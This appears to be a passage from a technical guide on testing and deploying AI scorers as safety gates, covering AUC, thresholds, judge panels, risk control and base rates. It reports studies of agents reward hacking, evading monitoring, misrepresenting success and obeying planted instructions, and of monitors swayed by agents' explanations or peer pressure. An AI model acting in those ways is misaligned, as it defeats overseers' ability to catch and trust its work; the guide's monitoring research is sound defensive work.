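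In one of those settings, the probe's and baseline's AUCs were too close to establish a difference, but at a 5% review rate the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. A repair can therefore be worthwhile for a gate even when AUC hardly changes. However, the probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and its AUC fell whenever the researchers trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other. Those tests also changed the model's numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the new problems may not account for the whole fall.

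If the probabilities aren't available, a developer can run the scorer several times and average the results. Each run generates a new rationale, so the average also reflects some of the uncertainty that a single rationale would miss. This takes several times as much compute, and it doesn't help if the scorer outputs 10 every time.

### Making the scale finer

Asking for a score out of 100 instead of 10 is an easy change, but its benefit is unpredictable. Liu and colleagues tested five scales, which started at 1 and ended at 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100, in 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Each scale was best in at least one combination. Developers therefore can't assume that the earlier result, that agreement with people was highest on a scale of 0 to 5, will hold for another scorer.

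A finer scale may help more when the developer also uses the probabilities the model assigns to each score. Moving from 9 points to 99 raised the share of ties in GPT-4o's most likely scores from 17% to 20%. But when Wang, Zhang and Choi rounded the expected score to a whole number, the same change reduced ties from 16% to 3%. For Llama, it reduced ties in the rounded scores from 26% of pairs to 7%. The model spread its probability over the additional values, although its most likely score was still a familiar number.

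Reducing ties helps only if the newly separated cases are in the right order. Adding random decimals to the scores would remove the ties without improving discrimination. The scale, like other settings, is best chosen using labelled cases. Liu and colleagues did this in 24 combinations, picking the scale on one set of cases and testing it on another. On average, the chosen scales did better than always using 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

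### Comparing records side by side

A scorer that gives two records a 10 may still identify the worse one when it reads them together. The most relevant test is in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), which introduces TRACE, a set of 517 human-checked synthetic coding records. Of these, 249 are benign and 268 contain reward hacking. Models judged the records either one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

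For GPT-5.2, the best model, the "detection rate" rose from 45% on single records to 63% on groups. The paper defines this rate as macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising benign records. It also describes the 63% as the share of hacks that the model found, which does not match that definition.

On the full set, a monitor with no false alarms would have a macro F1 of 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about 35%. A monitor that labelled every record benign would get 33%, and one that guessed at random would get about 50%. Neither of GPT-5.2's figures is enough to calculate its true positive rate, because macro F1 also depends on its false alarms and on the mix of records in the groups.

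Macro F1 also doesn't show whether comparing records improved how the monitor ranked them or only shifted its scores overall. Claude Opus 4.5, which gained the most from groups of ten (34 points), had flagged no benign records when it read them singly but had missed most of the hacks. A monitor that separates well but has too strict a threshold would show the same pattern. Seeing normal work next to a hack may only have made the model more likely to flag records, which a lower threshold on a numerical score could have achieved without grouping. Testing this would require numerical scores from both single and grouped readings, and the AUC for each.

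Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well the models named the kind of hack. Most of the improvement came from increasing the group from one record to five, and increasing it to ten added little. The models also did better as the share of benign records in the group rose from 25% to 90%. In a group made up mostly of hacks, cheating can look like the normal way to do the task.

This is a problem for a gate, which has to judge one action at a time, and whose decision shouldn't depend on what else arrived with it. One solution is to compare each new record with a fixed set of reference records, mostly ordinary ones for the same kind of task plus a few borderline cases. The record's score is the share of references it looks more dangerous than. With ten references, a record that looks worse than nine gets 0.9. The score then has a stable meaning, so the developer can set a threshold on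 it. No test on TRACE has tried this method, so it needs its own trial.

In a side-by-side comparison, a judge may favour the record it reads first, so the developer should run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Wang, Zhang and Choi did this and found that GPT-4o was more accurate when choosing between two responses (90.5%) than when scoring them separately (88.0%). The advantage was only about one point on the safety pairs, and the smaller models often did better with separate scores. Several long records may also not fit into a model's context window together, which is why Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten.

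### Averaging several models

Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging several runs of one model. Repeated runs cancel a model's random errors but not its systematic ones. If a model always overrates the danger of a public token, its average score will be too high as well, but another developer's model may not have the same bias. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8, the best single judge, raised the Spearman correlation with the reference scores from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to those two raised it to 0.92.

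These gains are small and probably somewhat overstated, because Apollo Research selected the best combinations using the same records on which it measured the gains. The cost savings may be more useful. Two cheap models together often did better than one run of an expensive model. Apollo's recommended cheap pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs about $0.044 per record, roughly a tenth of the price of Opus 4.8. Averaging also produces fractional scores, which allow more thresholds than a single judge's whole numbers.

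*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about panels, because the average of its four judges' scores had no clear relation to the human ratings. On several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Shared errors can explain much of the difference. Suppose m scorers have random errors of the same size, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Then

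error of the average / error of one scorer = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

| Correlation of errors | 2 scorers | 6 scorers | Unlimited scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Six scorers cut the error by more than half if their errors are independent, but only by a tenth if the errors have a correlation of 0.78. At that correlation, no number of scorers can cut the error by more than an eighth. A correlation of 0.78 is realistic, since Liu and colleagues measured that average among their six small judges, even though the judges came from several developers. Apollo Research found correlations as high within the Claude family.

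For scorers as weak as Scorer A, whether a panel is worth building depends on how correlated their errors are. One such scorer alone has an AUC of 0.57. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, six together would have an AUC of about 0.66 if their errors were independent, but only 0.58 if the correlation were 0.78.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were each close to guessing, and they failed on many of the same cases. When all the other judges were wrong, three of the four judges were each right at most 30% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a judge's accuracy would not have depended on whether the others were right. Some human labels may have been wrong in those cases, which would make the judges' errors look more alike than they were. The filter described earlier may also have left a high proportion of harmless outputs that fool automated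 judges.

Apollo's judges, by contrast, were mostly good to begin with and came from three developers. Because language models also produced the study's reference scores, only human labels could show how much of the gain is real. The two studies are compatible, since averaging can help when scorers already separate good outcomes from bad and fail on different cases, but not when none of them separates the outcomes.

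Averaging several judges' scores can work less well than using the best judge alone. Across ten settings, Liu and colleagues' equally weighted average of six judges had a mean correlation of 0.304 with human ratings, while the best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341. Weights learned from labelled data raised the combination to 0.383, but its advantage over the best single judge was not statistically clear. In one translation task, a single weak judge accounted for much of the poor result. Keeping only the two judges that did best on validation data and relearning the weights raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.16.

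Before building a panel, a developer should therefore check each candidate's AUC and measure how strongly the candidates' errors correlate within good outcomes and within bad ones. The developer should also rescale the scores to a common spread before averaging them. If one scorer uses only 9 and 10 while another uses the full range from 1 to 10, the second will largely determine the ranking by average score. Rescaling affects the ranking here because it changes how much each scorer counts.

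### Testing the repaired scorer on new cases

A developer usually designs a repair by studying the cases that the old scorer got wrong, so the new scorer will probably do better on those cases even if it is no better on others. Trying many repairs makes this worse. Suppose twenty new prompts for Scorer A all leave its true AUC at 0.57. If their measured AUCs varied independently, with the standard error of 0.038 calculated earlier for 200 cases, the highest would typically be about 0.64. The real figure would be lower because all the prompts are tested on the same cases, but the best-scoring prompt would still look like an improvement.

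The usual safeguard is to divide the labelled cases into three sets before starting. The developer writes repairs after reading the failures in the first set, chooses among them using the second, and keeps the third for a single final test. All attempts at the same task should go into the same set, because a repair fitted to one attempt may work only on near copies of it.

Liu and colleagues followed this practice, then added a stricter check by running their combined judge in six new settings after finalizing every choice. Its average advantage over the best single judge was 0.042 in the original ten settings and 0.039 over all sixteen, which implies about 0.035 in the new ones. The advantage would probably have dropped more if the repair had merely fitted the original cases.

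The final test should run the old and new scorers on the same cases and report an interval for the difference between them. It should also repeat the checks that exposed the original fault. If Scorer A's new prompt is supposed to stop it from rating the topic, the developer should again replace harmful answers with refusals, using requests that were not used to write the prompt.

Any change to the scorer calls for a new test, whether it is a new model version, a different scale, a switch to expected scores or another panel member. A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores is a partial exception because it can't change the AUC, but the false positive rate at the new threshold still needs measuring on cases that weren't used to set it. If the scorer fails the final test and the developer reads the failures to plan another repair, the test set becomes development data, and the next version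 will need new test cases.

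## Deciding whether the scorer may act as a gate

Half of the outputs in the test of Scorers A and B were bad. The proportion is far lower in real traffic, so a larger share of the outputs a gate blocks would be good. Suppose each scorer acts as a gate on 10,000 outputs, blocks every output it scores 10, and keeps the error rates it had in the test.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs blocked, if 1% are bad | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
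| Good outputs blocked | 3,960 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Precision if only 0.1% are bad | 0.1% | 1.4% |

A scorer must separate good outputs from bad to act as a gate, but that alone is not enough. Scorer B separates well, with an AUC of 0.91, but it blocks seven good outputs for every bad one when 1% of outputs are bad, and 71 for every bad one when 0.1% are.

Odds are the quickest way to work out precision. The odds that a blocked output is bad equal the odds that any output in the traffic is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. For Scorer B that ratio is 0.70/0.05 = 14, so odds of 1 to 99 become 14 to 99. For Scorer A it is only 1.25, so a block is very weak evidence that an output is bad. For half of all blocks to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the ratio has to be 99. With 70% detection, that requires a false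 positive rate of about 0.7%, or about 0.07% if the base rate is 0.1%.

The developer therefore needs an estimate of the base rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of two behaviours, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. At a base rate of 2%, Scorer B would have a precision of 22% if it scored each session once. A gate that judges single actions would probably do worse, because most actions in a bad session are ordinary.

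### False alarms over a whole session

A gate that checks every action in a task has many chances to interrupt it. If each harmless action has a probability p of raising a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n harmless actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates this probability for a false positive rate of 5% per action.

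| Harmless actions in the session | Sessions with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If false alarms were independent, the gate would need a false positive rate of about 0.26% per action to interrupt only 5% of harmless 20-action sessions. In real sessions, false alarms tend to cluster because whatever triggers one may well trigger another. At the same rate per action, clustered false alarms affect fewer sessions, so the developer should measure the share of sessions interrupted on whole sessions instead of deriving it from single actions.

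Gao's experiments show that a scorer with a good AUC can still fail as a gate. They used activation probes rather than language-model scorers, but the arithmetic is the same. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and one probe, applied just after the agent read a planted instruction, ranked the attempts with an AUC of 0.92. Gao set the probe's threshold so that safe attempts would raise an alarm in at most 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. The test is small, and counting an alarm in any of ten attempts is stricter than judging a single run.

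### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, such as ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and a miss counts as r units. The total loss is then the number of false alarms plus r times the number of misses. The table gives this total for 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad.

| Scores blocked | A, r = 50 | A, r = 200 | B, r = 50 | B, r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
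| None | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 6,460 | 13,960 | 1,995 | 6,495 |
| 9 and above | 8,175 | 10,425 | 3,220 | 3,970 |
| 8 and above | 9,160 | 9,910 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 7 and above (all) | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

With Scorer B, the threshold that minimizes the total loss from misses and false alarms moves from 10 to 9 as misses are given more weight. With Scorer A, the best policy is to block nothing when a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms and to block everything when it counts as much as 200, and neither policy needs a scorer. One of A's thresholds is best when a miss counts as much as about 79 to 198 false alarms, but it reduces the loss by at most 10% compared with the better of blocking nothing and blocking everything, whereas Scorer B can reduce it by up to 65%.

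Considering each score separately gives the same answer. Blocking outputs with a given score is worthwhile if more than 1/(1 + r) of them are bad, which is about 2% when r is 50. In this traffic, 12.4% of the outputs that Scorer B rates 10 are bad, compared with 1% of those it rates 9, so the gate should block only the outputs rated 10.

The estimate of r can be rough. A threshold of 10 is the best choice for Scorer B whenever a miss is between 7 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so a team doesn't need to settle whether r is 20 or 60. The base rate matters just as much. If it fell to 0.1%, a miss would have to be more than 71 times as bad as a false alarm for the gate to be worth running.

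### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Often nobody can say how much harm a missed bad outcome does, but the reviewers know how many false alarms they can handle. A threshold can be chosen from labelled cases to keep false alarms within that limit. The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the rate on those cases, because the good outcomes in the sample may have been unusually easy to classify. Risk control is a family of statistical methods that add a margin for this.

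*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses it on monitors that check a model's output as it is being written. A separate model scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. Each output counts as at most one false alarm, however many steps it has, so false alarms don't add up across steps.

The simpler of their two procedures needs only a count. If a threshold flags k of n good outcomes, it is acceptable when

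(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit,

and the developer chooses the acceptable threshold that flags the most. The extra 1 works like one more good outcome that the monitor wrongly flags. Scorer B at a threshold of 10 flagged 5 of 100 good outcomes, which counts as 6/101, or 5.9%. It therefore fails a limit of 5% and passes a limit of 6%.

This procedure keeps the false positive rate within the limit only on average. If many developers each drew their own labelled cases and followed it, their rates would average no more than the limit, but some would exceed it. A stricter procedure gives a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, that the rate for this particular threshold is within the limit. Scorer B had five false alarms, so the lowest limit it could meet with 95% confidence is just over 10%, by an exact binomial calculation.

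The stricter guarantee also needs a minimum number of independent good outcomes, even for a monitor that flags none of them. At 95% confidence, that minimum is about 3 divided by the limit on the false positive rate, by the rule of three. For a 5% limit, Gao gives the exact minimum as 59. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 good outcomes, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao correctly records this as an abstention rather than a false positive rate of zero, because any monitor that is switched off has no false positives.

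Both guarantees assume that the labelled cases come from the same traffic the gate will screen. In the experiment with planted instructions, Gao set thresholds for a limit of 10%, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%.

### The error that the guarantee leaves out

The method of Schirmer and colleagues guarantees a limit on one error rate, which the developer chooses. The other error rate then depends on how well the scorer separates good outcomes from bad. Here are both guarantees for Scorers A and B, with a limit of 6% and the 100 good and 100 bad outcomes from the test.

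| Guarantee | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 6% of good outcomes blocked | Can block nothing, so misses 100% of bad outcomes | Blocks at 10 and misses 30% of bad outcomes |
| At most 6% of bad outcomes missed | Blocks at 8 and above, including 90% of good outcomes | Blocks at 9 and above, including 30% of good outcomes |

All four guarantees hold, but Scorer A's two are useless because its miss rate and false positive rate add up to at least 90% at any threshold, compared with 100% for guessing. For Scorer B, the lowest total is 35%. Risk control can only change how the total is divided between the two errors.

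Schirmer and colleagues show this with real monitors. They monitored a small model's solutions to mathematics problems using two signals, one from a model trained to check steps of reasoning and the other from the small model's own confidence in the words it wrote. The small model was Mistral-7B. At a false positive rate of about 30%, the trained checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while Mistral's confidence caught around half.

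They found a similar contrast on harmful outputs. The false positive rate stayed within its limit on both datasets, but detection differed greatly. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the paper, gives the figures for a limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar data. It caught 32% on a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, not far above the 20% that random flagging would catch. A more complicated method that used the scores' full history caught 54% of those conversations, so the scores were only part of the problem. A developer whose gate reads several steps of the same output may therefore catch more by combining the scores.

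### A production case from education

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, responded when false alarms overwhelmed its reviewers. The company uses language models, which it calls evaluators, to check the tools' answers. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving unearned praise, and passes or fails the answer. Analysts read the failures. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of use and did not confirm 94% of them.

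The team changed 21 evaluators in three ways. It chose a judge model separately for each evaluator. It ran many of the judges several times and reported a failure only if every run failed the answer, stopping at the first pass to save money. It also softened the scoring instructions, telling judges to pass anything debatable, ignore isolated lapses, and assess the answer as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a checklist. Under the old instructions for unearned praise, for example, a judge had to fail an answer with three or more phrases of praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's mistakes.

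To measure the effect, the team ran the evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases before and after the changes. It also wrote 570 severe cases, each with a plain violation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that the team confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe cases caught, by evaluator | 73% to 100% | 100% |

Confirmed flags rose from 24 to 43. A stricter threshold on the same scores can't catch more bad outcomes, so the increase suggests that the evaluators also became better at telling good answers from bad. The two counts aren't fully comparable, though, because the team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. Some of the 3,978 earlier flags it dismissed may have been real failures.

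The 48.9% precision doesn't carry over to live traffic, because Rohlfs and colleagues chose the final settings using the same synthetic cases they report results on, and they chose the mix of failures in those cases. The study also doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed, because the team combined them differently for each evaluator.

The severe cases were a sensible safeguard, because a team that rewards evaluators for raising fewer alarms could otherwise end up with evaluators that never raise one. The team accepted evaluators for the most serious failures only if they caught all of their severe cases. But the cases are synthetic, and the team dropped any that were borderline, so catching all of them is weak evidence that an evaluator would catch subtler failures. There are also few cases, so an evaluator that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true detection rate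 as low as 73.5% on cases of the same kind.

Requiring every run to fail an answer before flagging it sets a threshold. With three runs, the number of failing verdicts is a score from 0 to 3, and the rule flags only a 3. If each run wrongly failed 5% of good answers and correctly failed 90% of bad ones, and the runs were independent, the rule would flag about 0.01% of good answers and 73% of bad ones. In practice, runs of the same model repeat many of the same mistakes, so both the reduction in false alarms and the loss in detection would be smaller.

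MagicSchool could accept that loss because its evaluators work after the fact and don't block anything. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen. Rohlfs and colleagues write that the unanimous rule would not be appropriate for front-line moderation, so a developer building a gate should adopt the paired test sets before the rule.

A panel can also fail when its members see the same misleading information. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six open-weight models voted on whether content was unsafe. When each model first read a message from a supposed fellow reviewer with the wrong verdict, the panel's false positive rate rose from 43% to 100%. The individual reviewers' rate also rose, from 56.5% to 87.5%, so the message had affected their judgments before the votes were combined. If reviewers will see an earlier alert or one another's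 verdicts in deployment, they should see them in the test too.

MagicSchool also tried to repair five broader evaluators, most of them meant to check whether an answer followed every instruction in a conversation. The best versions of these evaluators still flagged between 2% and 21% of test cases, and the team didn't accept them. The team now thinks separate evaluators for the few most important instructions would work better.

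### An acceptance checklist

The conditions for accepting a gate should be written down before the final test, because a looser limit is easy to justify once the results are in. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of reward-hacking monitors, set two such conditions for its main test. A monitor needed an AUC of at least 0.70 between attempted hacks and honest failures that could be mistaken for them, and a false positive rate of at most 20% on honest failures. Requiring both makes sense because a monitor can meet either one alone and still be useless. However, these limits are too loose for a gate on ordinary work, where a 20% false positive rate would block 1,980 of 9,900 good outputs.

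A scorer is ready to act as a gate if all of these are true:

1. The labels and the scorer's prompt use the same written definition of a bad outcome.
2. Nobody used the final test cases to design the scorer or choose its settings.
3. At the chosen threshold, even the upper end of the interval for the false positive rate is within what reviewers can handle, on ordinary records and on harmless ones that look alarming.
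4. The share of harmless sessions that the gate interrupts is also acceptable.
5. Even the lower end of the interval for the detection rate would justify the cost of the false alarms.
6. The developer has calculated precision at the expected base rate and at a tenth of it, and reviewers would still take the alarms seriously.
7. The gate catches every severe case.
8. The score falls when an acceptable response or action replaces the harmful one.
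9. A refusal, timeout or malformed answer from the scorer holds the output back instead of letting it through.
10. A named person can release an output that the gate has wrongly blocked.

Scorer A fails the third condition at any threshold that blocks anything. Whether scorer B passes depends on the reviewers. At a threshold of 10, the interval for B's false positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so the present test can't show that B meets a limit of 10%. If a new test with 200 ordinary good outcomes produced ten false alarms, the interval would run from about 3% to 9% and B would pass that part of the condition. B probably can't meet a limit of 5%, because testing more cases would narrow the interval without lowering B's true rate.

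The seventh condition is deliberately strict. If the scorer misses even one severe case, somebody should understand why before the gate goes live, although a single miss doesn't prove that the scorer is bad.

### Uses for a scorer that fails

A scorer that can't be used to block outputs may still help reviewers decide what to read first. Suppose they have time to read 500 of 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are bad. They would find about 5 bad outputs by reading at random, about 6 by reading a random selection of the outputs that Scorer A scored 10, and about 62 by doing the same with Scorer B. B is worth using for this even where it blocks too much to act as a gate. One extra bad output for every 500 read is unlikely to justify running A, so it is better to switch A off until somebody repairs it.

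Scorer B could also be the first stage in a chain. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would send 507 of the 10,000 outputs, including 7 of the 10 bad ones, to a slower and more accurate reviewer. The chain could catch at most 70% of the bad outputs, so a lower threshold may be better for a first stage than for a gate.

Estimating how common bad outcomes are, the use for which Hall and Thompson found AI auditors most promising, is less forgiving than it looks. If the developer knows both error rates, the calculation is

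base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

At a threshold of 10 and a base rate of 1%, Scorer B flags 5.65% of outputs, and the formula correctly estimates the base rate as 0.0065/0.65 = 1%. But if the developer believed B's false positive rate was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.5%. The same one-percentage-point mistake with Scorer A would give an estimate of about 10%. When bad outcomes are rare, it is safer to have people check a sample of the flagged and unflagged outputs.

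### Checks in use

The easiest check on a running gate is to track the share of outputs that get the maximum score, which requires no labels. For Scorer B at a base rate of 1%, that share should be about 5.7%. With 10,000 outputs a day, chance alone would rarely move it by more than half a percentage point, so a rise to 8% needs an explanation. The developer can look for one by rescoring a fixed set of old records. If their scores have also risen, the scorer has changed; if not, the traffic probably has.

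A stable share doesn't prove that the gate still catches bad outputs. Finding misses by reading unblocked outputs is slow, because only about 1 in 315 of them would be bad with Scorer B at this base rate. The developer can instead seed the traffic with known bad cases, which reach the scorer like any others but can't take effect even if it passes them. If the developer seeds 50 a week and B still catches 70%, it should catch about 35, and would catch 28 or fewer by chance in only about one week in 40. The developer should replace the seeds regularly and add harmless ones to check that the scorer hasn't started to flag everything.

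A change in any of three things calls for a full retest, even when these checks look normal.

A threshold chosen for one scorer should not be reused for its successor. Quan and colleagues flagged records that scored 50 or more out of 100 with every model they tested, and the false positive rate was 2.2% with a Gemini model and 35.3% with GPT-5 Nano. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the judge model cut the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a single day. The answers had not got worse, but the team took some time to establish that. A stronger model can also fail in a new way. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to label the records when Hall and Thompson tried them as auditors with a prompt close to METR's original one. Where the provider allows it, the developer should pin the model version so that an upgrade can't happen unannounced.

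When the monitored model changes, the retest should include both good and bad records from the new agent. That agent may misbehave in ways the test cases don't include, or its explanations may be more likely to persuade the scorer. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning from the Hugging Face investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

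New users, tools or tasks can add new kinds of harmless outputs to the traffic, and the false positive rate can double, as it nearly did in Gao's experiment. Precision can also fall while the scorer's error rates stay the same. If a safer agent reduces the base rate from 1% to 0.1%, Scorer B's precision drops from 12.4% to 1.4%, and the team has to decide again whether the gate is justified.
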